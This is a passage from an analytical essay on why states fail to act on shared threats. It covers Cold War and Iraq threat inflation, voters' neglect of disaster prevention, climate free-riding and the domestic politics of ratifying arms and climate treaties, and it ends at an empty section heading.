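The "bomber gap" a few years later was a much larger error. In 1955 the Soviet air force apparently flew the same bombers past foreign observers in Moscow more than once. American intelligence came to expect the Soviet Union to have about 800 heavy bombers by around 1960, but it built fewer than 200. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes how few sources analysts had on a country that tried to control every aspect of national life.

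The "missile gap" controversy followed. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched two Sputniks, American analysts suggested that its missile programme might be on a "crash" basis. The CIA (1975) traces the controversy to that estimate and to a lack of information that lasted until late 1961. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists the agencies' 1960 forecasts. In September 1961, new intelligence led the agencies to revise their figures sharply. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the new estimate as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

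| Soviet intercontinental missiles ready on launchers | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | Estimate for 1961, made that September | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1963 | Forecast in September 1961 for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 150 | 10–25 | 400 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 10–25 | 200 | 75–125 |
| Air Force | 200 | About 50 | 700 | About 250 |

Even the new estimate for 1961 was probably too high, since later accounts usually put the true number at about four. The order of the forecasts matches the services' interests. The Air Force, which had the bombers and was building land-based missiles, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecast was three times as high as the Army's and Navy's. The Air Force also responded to evidence, cutting its figure for 1961 by three-quarters,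 though it remained well above the others.

Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, call the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Both are former CIA analysts and the agency published their study, so they are not neutral judges of its good faith, but they list biased analysis among the causes of the error, along with Soviet secrecy and deceptive Soviet announcements. In an earlier secret estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, intelligence analysts called their own projections "highly tentative". That caution was missing from the 1960 election campaign, in which John Kennedy blamed the Republicans for the missile gap. The exaggeration therefore began with an honest error and Khrushchev's boasts, and politicians added to it.

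Analysts also underestimated threats, as Wohlstetter showed. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons, which it later did. This gave critics of the CIA a valid complaint. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside experts led by the historian Richard Pipes reinterpret the secret evidence.

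The panel, known as Team B, forecast perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had about 235 by then. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new system for detecting submarines by sound, and suggested this might mean it already had a system that worked in some other way. By that reasoning, almost no finding could show that such a system did not exist.

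### Iraq, 2002–03

Kaufmann's main case is the campaign for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Some of the secret assessments soon became public, so one can compare what officials said with what their own agencies had told them.

| Claim | What agencies had reported | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq may have helped the attackers of 11 September 2001. | The FBI and CIA had said for months that there was nothing to a reported meeting in Prague. | President Bush acknowledged in September 2003 that there was no evidence of Iraqi involvement. |
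| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. | Most agencies agreed, but the State Department's intelligence bureau did not. | Investigators found no active programme. |
| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. | Many experts thought this likely, but military intelligence had no reliable information on chemical production or stocks. | David Kay, who led the search, said he did not think the weapons existed. |

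Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorize force against Iraq, the Bush administration published part of an intelligence estimate but kept 40 caveats and dissents secret. According to the estimate, Saddam Hussein was unlikely to make an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003. In polls before the war, between 45 and 66 per cent of Americans believed that Saddam had helped the September 11 attackers.

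Kaufmann concludes that officials chose intelligence for its political usefulness, but he goes too far in clearing the agencies of blame for the errors. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had overstated most of the main judgments in their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions, although Kaufmann cites many complaints of pressure. On Iraq's weapons, officials removed the doubts from estimates that were already too high. The claim linking Iraq to September 11 is the clearest case of inflation because officials kept repeating the Prague story after their own agencies had rejected it.

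Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, argues that the administration's case for war was well within the normal range of national-security argument on both left and right. A very low threshold for action can be reasonable. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2001 that the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. A 1 per cent threshold makes sense if a missed threat would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. But if the false alarm is itself a war, and a missed threat would do only three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Kaufmann notes that the administration also played down the costs of the war, which made a low threshold look more reasonable.

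The Iraq war also tested the idea that democracies soon correct their mistakes. In early 2004, 57 per cent of Americans still believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Approval of Bush's handling of the war had fallen sharply, but Kaufmann attributes this to casualties and continued fighting rather than to doubts about the original claims.

### False alarms, missed threats and sincere beliefs

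A false alarm does not prove that anyone exaggerated. If advisers warn of dangers that have a 25 per cent chance of happening, three out of four warnings will prove false, even if the public wants to be warned at those odds. A warning can also look foolish because people acted on it and prevented the danger. Kaufmann's four signs are useful here because they concern what people knew when they spoke. He admits that one case cannot show how common threat inflation is.

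The Cato Institute thinks that alarmism rarely works, although politicians try it constantly. Supporters of military spending are not the only ones who use it. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) describes a long tradition of appeals to fear in both American parties, using climate change and China as her two examples.

People disagree most about motives. The Cato Institute argues that countries misjudge threats mainly because leaders deliberately mislead the public. It suspects that scholars prefer to blame misperception because that makes their advice valuable and offends no powerful interest. But Cato is a libertarian think tank that wants a less interventionist foreign policy, so its explanation also serves its own aims. The CIA's missile forecasts show that people can greatly overestimate a threat without intending to deceive anyone. And if Snyder is right,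 people may come to sincerely believe claims that were first made to win support.

### How the rival responds

Threat inflation could replace the security dilemma as an explanation only if rivals did not react to it. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. Suppose the evidence supports a figure of 75 per cent, but officials persuade their government that it is 50. The government arms. Its rival sees the new weapons and hears speeches about its own aggression, so it becomes less confident of restraint and arms too. The officials' warning then looks correct, and mutual fear can sustain the competition that domestic politics started.

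Bird and Bird write that the missile-gap alarm of 1957 similarly led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen programmes for strategic attack, although the real gap favoured the United States. In 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, questioned whether the planned American missile force was too large, because officials had based its size on the exaggerated estimates. He also warned that it might affect a future Soviet build-up. His argument had little effect, and that November officials still settled on 1,200 intercontinental missiles.

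The Soviet Union also had reason to worry when the Americans corrected their mistake. In October 1961 Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States was far ahead, and Khrushchev could no longer bluff. A year later he was putting missiles in Cuba, partly, as Jervis notes, for greater security against an American first strike.

Inspections can calm such fears only if people trust the inspectors. By March 2003 UN inspectors had found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in Iraq, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no active nuclear programme. Cheney said the agency's director was wrong. In a poll the previous December, Americans said by 52 to 36 per cent that they would trust the administration over international inspectors.

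## Do elections and domestic losers hold back action on slow global threats?

Politicians can win votes by exaggerating a threat, and they can also ignore a real one without losing votes. If a danger may not arrive for decades, the people who pay to prevent it will vote many times before anyone sees the benefit. Elections could therefore delay action on a global threat even if no government feared another. They could also make rivalries worse if voters prefer leaders who look tough.

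### Votes for relief but not for prevention

Natural disasters are a useful test because no foreign rival is involved and people can measure the damage. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the vote in American counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They tested whether the president's party did better where spending had risen in the three years before an election, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result.

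Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county when relief there rose from $1 to $10 per person. Healy and Malhotra separately estimate, based on a 1 per cent rise in relief nationwide, that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote, although they estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. At the long-run rate, spending $27,000 on preparedness would prevent about $400,000 of damage. That rate is an average, and the next project would probably return less if governments already fund the most urgent ones. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

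The title of the article blames short-sighted voters, but the results point to something else.

| Possible reason why preparedness wins no votes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters credit the wrong president. | Count only projects that began and ended within one term. | Still no reward |
| Voters remember only recent spending. | Count only the year before the election. | Much the same as over three years |
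| Voters notice only large projects. | Look for a reward above some size. | None |
| Voters want money paid to them. | Separate direct payments from collective spending. | Only direct relief payments win votes |

The second test doesn't rule out short-sightedness, because a voter who cares little about future floods would ignore a levee whenever the government built it. The last test is more informative because clearing debris after a storm helps a town immediately. Voters who were merely impatient should have rewarded it, yet it won no more votes than preparedness did. Healy and Malhotra's estimate for preparedness delivered as direct payments is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

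Voters may also know too little about prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information or were misinformed about its advantages over relief, rather than because they lacked experience with disasters. Prevention is harder to notice than a relief cheque, since people whose houses did not flood may never learn why.

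An arms treaty or a cut in emissions resembles the levee, but its benefit is spread over the whole world, so each voter's share is even smaller. A missile contract is more like the cheque because it pays wages to people who know where the money came from. This analogy comes from American disasters, and nobody has measured how many votes a president gains by preventing a nuclear war.

### Looking tough

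Voters also judge whether a candidate seems strong enough to lead in a crisis. Friedman (2023), in *The Commander-in-Chief Test*, argues that this makes American policy more hawkish than voters want. He uses polls, survey experiments and archives on cases from Vietnam to the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan. On his account, leaders adopt hawkish policies partly to show that they are tough, and accept that many voters will dislike the policies.

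Suppose a candidate who takes a position one step more hawkish than voters want loses 1 point for agreement but gains 2 for strength, a net gain of 1. His opponent has the same incentive and takes the same step. Neither now looks stronger than the other, and voters are left with a policy they like less than the one they started with, even though both candidates were responding to public opinion.

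Kennedy's campaign over the missile gap fits this pattern, as does his inaugural promise to "pay any price, bear any burden". But Soviet leaders could hear such promises too, and could not easily tell whether they were messages for American voters or actual plans. Friedman thinks voters would probably do better to judge candidates on the issues, because candidates work hard to manipulate how competent they look.

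In *The Insiders' Game*, Saunders (2024) doubts that voters are the main constraint. She argues that presidents deciding on war and peace worry mostly about elites, meaning their own advisers, legislators and military officials. She seeks to explain why democratic leaders sometimes continue or escalate wars that the public has turned against. Her examples are Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon late in the Vietnam War and Barack Obama in Afghanistan.

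These cases count against the simple view that voters restrain their leaders, but less clearly against Friedman, who argues that presidents will also do unpopular things to look strong. Presidents who no longer face an election are a better test. In December 1972, a month after his re-election, Nixon ordered some of the heaviest bombing of the Vietnam War. The bombing could no longer win him votes, which fits Saunders's account better, although he may have thought it would improve the terms of a settlement.

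Whether a state acts on a slow threat depends partly on whether its leader answers to voters or to elites. If Saunders is right, a president could negotiate deep arms cuts that most voters favour and still abandon them because senior officers and a few senators object. Even strong public fear of nuclear war would then have little effect on policy.

### Feared, but rarely a priority

The public fears nuclear war but seldom puts it near the top of its concerns. *Making the threat of nuclear war personal*, from the Stanford security centre CISAC, describes a 2020 survey in which millennials chose the most important issues affecting people around the world. Corruption came first with 54 per cent and unemployment second with 52. Global warming was eighth with 40 per cent, and nuclear war was far down the list.

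*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears and gathers survey evidence from the Cold War and since. Many Americans and Russians have believed that a nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. The article draws two explanations for this from a 1986 study by Howard Schuman and his colleagues. People saw unemployment and inflation as problems "here and now" but nuclear war as a worry for "the distant future", and they believed they could do nothing about it.

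Ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation for inaction. The nuclear specialists surveyed for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5 per cent, half the public's estimate. In *Nuclear Fears*, Rühle (2022) likewise disputes the complaint that the public has become apathetic about nuclear weapons, though he works for NATO, which relies on them.

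Even the experts' lower figure, 5 per cent over about 20 years, is alarming over a long enough period. If the risk stays constant, it is roughly 1 per cent in a four-year presidential term and 23 per cent in a century. A president who does nothing will almost certainly leave office without a catastrophe, and so will the next one. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) compares nuclear war with hundred-year floods and pandemics, which each government can reasonably expect to avoid but which eventually happen.

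The "distant future" part of the explanation looks weaker now than in 1986. *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports polls in which 46 per cent of Americans, 43 per cent of British and French people and 40 per cent of Germans thought a world war likely within five years. Some of them may have imagined a war without nuclear weapons, but they still thought the danger was near. If such people still rank nuclear war below the cost of living, the better explanation is that they believe they can do nothing about it. That belief is at least partly mistaken. The experts in the nuclear survey thought the risk would fall by about a fifth if nuclear states reviewed their own safeguards against accidental launch.

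The 2026 article also makes the harsher argument that the living are passing the risk to people who come after them. Most people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major war less frequent but much more damaging when deterrence fails. The living enjoy most of the extra peace, while much of the expected damage falls on later generations, other countries and other species.

Some invented numbers illustrate the bargain. Suppose deterrence brings each generation 10 units of benefit by preventing conventional wars, but carries a 6 per cent chance of a nuclear war in that generation's lifetime. The war would do 100 units of harm to the living and 1,000 to everyone after them. The expected harm to the living is 6, less than the benefit of 10, so they gain by keeping their weapons. The expected harm to humanity as a whole is 66. If each later generation faces the same choice and makes it the same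 way, the chance of a nuclear war within ten generations is about 46 per cent.

Most supporters of nuclear deterrence are realists who expect wars to continue. Rendall (2007) argued in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that they should therefore want deep cuts in arsenals, even if this made deterrence less stable. If the weapons will be fired one day, their number matters a great deal to whoever is alive then.

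The bargain, in which the living leave the harm to later generations, fits badly with surveys of what people think. Someone who expects to die in a nuclear war is not trying to leave the harm to his grandchildren, and *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* accepts that the public doesn't seem to calculate this way. The argument better explains why neglect lasts, because the people with the most to lose from it have no vote and no politician has to answer to them.

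### Climate policy, where armies matter little

Climate policy is a cleaner test of how much voters delay action than nuclear policy, where fear of a rival is always present as well, so the effect of voters can't be isolated. Fear of invasion isn't why governments put off a carbon tax, yet they have acted on climate change far more slowly than the danger warrants. States can therefore fail to act on a global threat even when the security dilemma plays little part.

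The usual explanation is still international. Emissions mix in the atmosphere, so a country that cuts them bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Each country would like the others to cut while it keeps emitting, which economists call free-riding. Suppose there are ten countries, and each cut costs the country making it 3 units but gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 unit each. A country that cuts alone loses 2 units, but if all ten cut, each gains 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its cause is anarchy, as in the security dilemma, but the countries are not afraid of one another.

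In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) used quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites to review the evidence that free-riding is the main obstacle to climate action. They found it weak relative to the theory's influence. If the theory were right, governments should act when others act and do little without a treaty that restrains free-riders. They found instead that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, with or without such a treaty.

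Some scholars think conflict within countries explains the record better than relations between them. Climate policy hurts coal companies, their workers and the towns that depend on them, while it helps others, such as makers of wind turbines. The losers know who they are and fight hard, but most of the people who would benefit from a stable climate hardly notice any single law. Policy advances when the winners gain power and retreats when they lose it. When the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, no other government left with it.

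Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that this evidence does not exclude free-riding. A small change to the example shows how they could be right. Suppose each country chooses how much to cut, and each further unit costs more than the last, with the first costing about 1, the second about 2 and the tenth about 10. Each unit is again worth 1 to each of the ten countries. A country that thinks only of itself makes one unit of cuts, even without a treaty. It does this whatever the others do, because their cuts don't change the cost or the value to it of its own next unit. Yet the ten countries together would do best if each made ten units of cuts.

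In this example, every government acts unilaterally and none reciprocates, as Aklin and Mildenberger describe. But free-riding still prevents nine-tenths of the worthwhile cuts. Their evidence does count against the cruder claim that countries do nothing unless others move first.

If a government counts every cost twice because domestic losers, such as coal towns, will punish it at the polls, it stops at half a unit. But a government with no coal towns that expects half as much benefit from each cut would also stop at half a unit. Nobody could tell the two apart from their emissions alone. Aklin and Mildenberger concede that the rival theories often predict the same behaviour.

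The two explanations can also work together. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, published by the British Academy, notes that the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby against the policy. The paper treats this pressure as a source of the collective-action problem because it makes each government more reluctant to contribute.

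### What would settle it

Some policies would benefit a country even if nobody else acted. A government that stops subsidising petrol, for example, saves money and gets cleaner air. Free-riding therefore doesn't explain why a government would keep the subsidy, and opposition from domestic losers is the more likely cause. If a rich country with no coal, oil or car industry to protect makes only the emissions cuts whose domestic benefits exceed their costs, free-riding is the more likely reason it doesn't cut further. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need to compare many such countries and policies and estimate how much each cut benefited the country that made it.

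Private records would also help, because opponents of a carbon tax have good reason to say in public that other countries will not follow. It sounds better than defending a client's profits. If ministers give the same reason in confidential papers, and drop their objection once other countries make binding commitments, that would be good evidence of free-riding. If they instead write about marginal seats and coal unions, Aklin and Mildenberger would have the better case.

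*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023) uses three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries to study how conditional pledges, in which a state promises to act if others do, affect public opinion. If such pledges greatly raised support for costly policies, voters would seem to care about free-riding, but that would not show that their governments do, particularly if Saunders is right about whom leaders listen to.

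### Delay without elections

The Soviet Union built an enormous nuclear arsenal without competitive elections. China, which has no competitive national elections either, emits more carbon dioxide than any other country, is still building coal plants, and is expanding its nuclear forces. Competitive elections therefore can't be necessary for a state to build up nuclear weapons or delay action on climate change. Short terms of office don't explain the Soviet case either, since Brezhnev led the country for 18 years and could expect to live with the results of his decisions.

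This is a serious objection to the claim that elections are the main cause, but a weaker one to the claim that they contribute in democracies, where they can affect what a government buys and when. Fordham compared presidents and found that Republicans and Democrats divided the Pentagon's budget differently. An autocracy may arrive at a similar total through a different process.

The objection weakens the argument about voters more than the argument about domestic losers. China has coal companies, miners and provincial officials who depend on both, and such groups can resist a policy inside a ministry as well as at the polls. Saunders's argument also applies to autocracies, with some adjustment. A leader who needn't worry about the public still needs the support of generals, security chiefs and senior party members, and he can reward them directly with budgets and posts. If anything, he has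 more reason than an elected president to prefer such rewards to a safer planet, because he has few supporters and each receives a large share.

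## Why do treaties that governments have signed fail at home?

Two leaders who trust each other can sign a treaty that then fails because people at home refuse to approve it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes such negotiations as a two-level game. Each leader bargains with a foreign counterpart and also with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home who can block the deal. A leader's win-set is the set of agreements that those at home would approve, and a treaty is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

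Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any consent an agreement needs at home, whether or not anyone votes. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say in approving the London Naval Treaty.

### A treaty that both leaders want

Suppose two countries are negotiating an equal percentage cut in their missiles. Both leaders want 50 per cent. The first country's legislature will accept at most 30. The second country's generals insist on at least 40, because they think a smaller cut isn't worth letting in foreign inspectors. No figure satisfies both the legislature and the generals, so there is no treaty, even though the leaders agree on 50 and neither is afraid of the other.

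The first leader can try a side payment, which is a benefit offered to people at home in return for their support. If new bombers persuade the legislature to accept a 45 per cent cut, any cut between 40 and 45 per cent can pass, and both leaders will choose 45 because it is closest to what they want. But if the bombers add as much striking power as 15 per cent of the old missile force, the net cut is only 30 per cent, which the legislature would have accepted from the start. If the second country's generals counted the bombers, they would reject the treaty.

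A country's win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, is larger when having no agreement would hurt more. Legislators have to compare a treaty with no treaty, rather than with a better treaty, so those who would lose little without one are freer to reject it. Putnam thinks this gives large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States smaller win-sets than small trading nations. Win-sets also depend on ratification rules. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. Strong party discipline and a popular leader make approval easier, while publicity can make it harder by drawing in people who don't much mind if the talks fail.

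Arms control is especially difficult because opinion at home mostly favors deeper cuts to the enemy's arsenal. On economic questions, by contrast, a leader may find allies inside the other country. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. A minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and Putnam argues that these minorities prevailed only because of the foreign pressure.

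Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. Voluntary defection is cheating by a government that could have kept its word. Involuntary defection happens when a government can't deliver what it promised because ratification fails. The prospect of future dealings discourages voluntary defection but does little to prevent the involuntary kind, and inspectors can't detect in advance that a senate will vote no. A government may also blame its legislature for a refusal that was really its own. Sometimes the leader is the obstacle to ratification. Putnam reports that perhaps 80 per cent of the Senate would have approved the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with reservations that Britain and France could accept, but President Wilson rejected those reservations.

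A tight limit at home can be an advantage in bargaining, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out almost thirty years before Putnam. Suppose now that the first leader wants as shallow a cut as possible. If his legislature would accept 60 per cent, the second leader can hold out for 50. If it would accept no more than 41, the first leader can truthfully say that nothing higher will pass, and the second must settle for 40 or 41. But if the legislature's limit is 39, there is no treaty. American negotiators used this tactic over the Panama Canal, repeatedly warning Panama that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. A dictator would struggle to do the same, because nobody would believe that his legislature could stop him.

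### Why doves pay more

The saying that only Nixon could go to China means that voters and legislators will accept concessions from a hawk that they would reject from a dove. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that a dove can also get a treaty ratified, but has to offer more in return for support.

In their model, the president knows whether the rival will comply with a treaty, but most senators do not. Suppose senators put the chance of compliance at 70 per cent, and a treaty is worth 1 to them if the rival complies and −3 if it cheats. Its expected value is −0.2 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3), so they would reject it. But if a hawkish president signs it, they can infer that the rival will comply, because he would not have agreed to cut weapons otherwise. A dovish president might sign either way, since he wants to spend less on weapons whatever the rival does. His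 signature therefore leaves their estimate at 70 per cent, and they reject the treaty.

The dove can get round this by using a side payment to win the endorsement of a hawkish senator who knows the subject. Colleagues can trust the endorsement even though the president bought it, but only if they can see the price and know roughly what the senator would have charged for a bad treaty. If the senator would want 2 units of new military spending to endorse a safe treaty and 8 to endorse a dangerous one, colleagues who see him settle for 2 can conclude that the treaty is safe.

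Kreps and her co-authors list 15 major arms control agreements since 1945 that included Moscow. The Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. If the two failures were random, both would be Democratic treaties about one time in seven, so the count alone is weak evidence that the president's party matters. The Senate also took until 1990 to approve two nuclear testing agreements that Republican presidents signed in the 1970s.

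| Agreement | Signed under | Result in the Senate | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | 100% |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | Withdrawn in 1980 | No vote |
| START II (1993) | George H. W. Bush, Republican | 87–4 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, or SORT (2002) | George W. Bush, Republican | Unanimous | 100% |
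| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | About a third |

A simpler explanation also fits these votes. Democrats have supported arms treaties whoever signed them, while many Republicans support them only under a Republican president. Republican presidents would therefore win Senate approval more easily even if no senator inferred anything from a signature. Kreps and colleagues accept that the two explanations are hard to separate, because in their model a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish one.

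Hawks do not necessarily make more treaties, even though they can get them ratified more easily. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawks can more credibly threaten to walk away and renegotiate after an election. This can lead them to turn down agreements that would benefit both sides.

### What Carter and Obama paid

The case studies support the idea of a premium better than the vote counts do. Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber before the Senate considered the SALT agreements of 1972, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway".

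SALT II, which Jimmy Carter signed with Leonid Brezhnev in June 1979, set broader limits on long-range missiles and bombers. Carter had already cancelled the B-1 bomber, a decision his critics called unilateral disarmament. Senator Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The White House therefore turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. Nunn wanted the military budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter resisted for months, partly because more spending would anger liberal senators, but on 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 per cent.

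By then senators were less willing to trust Moscow. A dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by only 9 votes to 6 in November. Carter withdrew it from consideration after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate, believes the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid or late August.

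If Caldwell is right, both explanations are needed, because bargaining at home held up the treaty until December and Soviet conduct then made it impossible to pass. If approval had required only a simple majority, the treaty might have come into force before the invasion, though the invasion could still have ended it later.

Barack Obama faced a similar problem with New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. He expected little trouble, because the Moscow Treaty had set a comparable limit and passed easily. But he needed at least nine Republican votes. When he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons facilities. After Republicans gained seats that November, he raised this to about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators that the treaty would not limit missile defence.

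His main target, Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, opposed the treaty even after at least thirty exchanges with the administration. Obama then won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and the Senate approved the treaty in December. Tennessee has one of the main plants that the money would modernise, and its other senator, Lamar Alexander, also voted for the treaty. Local interest may have helped, although Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups take part in arms control debates.

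Because of side payments like these, overall military effort falls by less than a treaty's cuts suggest. Yet the Soviet Union apparently did not object to Carter's spending increases, nor Russia to Obama's, as the generals in the example would have. This counts against the idea that Moscow treats any American increase as a threat.

### The test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Bill Clinton signed it in 1996, but in October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Only four Republicans supported it. Opponents argued that monitors could miss very small explosions, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads to be sure they worked.

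Only the first objection concerns cheating. The second would apply even if every other country kept the treaty perfectly. Fear of a rival is also an incomplete explanation because the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so a ban would have preserved a large American lead in test data. (Opponents could reply that a cheater would gradually close the gap.)

Party politics affected the timing of the vote. Clinton asked for a delay when he saw he would lose, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for one too. But postponing the vote required unanimous consent, and a few Republicans who wanted to defeat the treaty refused. With more time Clinton might have found someone like Nunn, though he would have needed far more Republican votes than Obama later did.

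Restraint can continue after ratification fails, because a president who wants to hold back can often do so without a binding treaty, as long as the rival does the same. The American moratorium on nuclear tests, which began in 1992, continued after the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The two superpowers also broadly observed the unratified SALT II treaty until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned its limits.

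### Kyoto and Paris

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The resolution opposed any agreement that would bind rich countries to new limits without also binding developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

By Schelling's reasoning, such a visible constraint should have helped American negotiators win commitments from China and India, but governments had already agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the coming talks would add no commitments for developing countries. Both sides had restricted their own options in advance, and their win-sets did not overlap. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 anyway and never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption for developing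 countries and the cost to the economy.

The unanimous vote doesn't show which objection mattered more. Senators could support the resolution because they feared that other countries would free-ride or because they wanted to protect coal and car companies, the domestic losers in the distributive account of climate policy. Robert Byrd, one of the resolution's two sponsors, represented West Virginia, a coal state.

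Negotiators designed the Paris Agreement of 2015 partly to avoid a vote in the US Senate. Each government sets its own emissions target, and the agreement does not legally oblige it to meet that target. On the last day, American officials noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts, and had the word changed to "should". Obama could then join on his own authority.

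When a president joins an agreement without Senate approval, a later president can leave it the same way. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Senate approval might not have prevented this. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking for a vote, even though the Senate had approved it by 88 to 2. Laws and investments at home probably protect a commitment better than the legal form of the agreement does, because they create companies and workers who lose if a later government changes course.

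### Distrust of the rival or of the president?

Senators who oppose arms treaties often say that the other side will cheat or that nobody could detect the cheating. If they believe this, the security dilemma partly explains the domestic veto.

Suppose each of 100 senators favours a treaty only if they think the rival is at least two-thirds likely to hold back, the threshold from the stag hunt. If their estimates are spread evenly between 40 and 100 per cent, about 56 of them favour the treaty. The average estimate, 70 per cent, is above the threshold, yet the treaty falls 11 votes short of the 67 it needs. Because the Senate requires a two-thirds majority, moderate distrust is enough to block the treaty, even without opposition from a lobby or party. If better inspections added ten points to every doubtful senator's estimate, about 72 would vote in favour.

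The Moscow Treaty and New START provide a rough test of whether the distrust is sincere. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of an older agreement, START I, which was due to expire in 2009. Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered, but no senator voted against it. New START had a new inspection system, and 26 senators voted against it. If worries about cheating had decided the votes, the treaty with weaker verification should have drawn more opposition.

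But Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, so senators had better reason for suspicion in 2010. Some of their objections had little to do with cheating, such as that the treaty ignored Russia's much larger number of short-range nuclear weapons. Some senators distrusted Obama more than they distrusted Moscow. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, thought George W. Bush could have told legislators to trust him, whereas they doubted Obama had got the best deal he could.

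Distrust of the president matters because it calls for a different remedy from distrust of Russia. More inspectors in Russia would not have reassured a senator who thought Obama had given too much away, but a respected Republican's endorsement might have. New warhead facilities would not make cheating easier to detect, but they could make it less dangerous. A senator who feared Russian cheating and one who simply wanted the facilities would therefore both ask for modernisation money, so the request doesn't settle which motive a senator had.

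### Ratification in Moscow and Beijing

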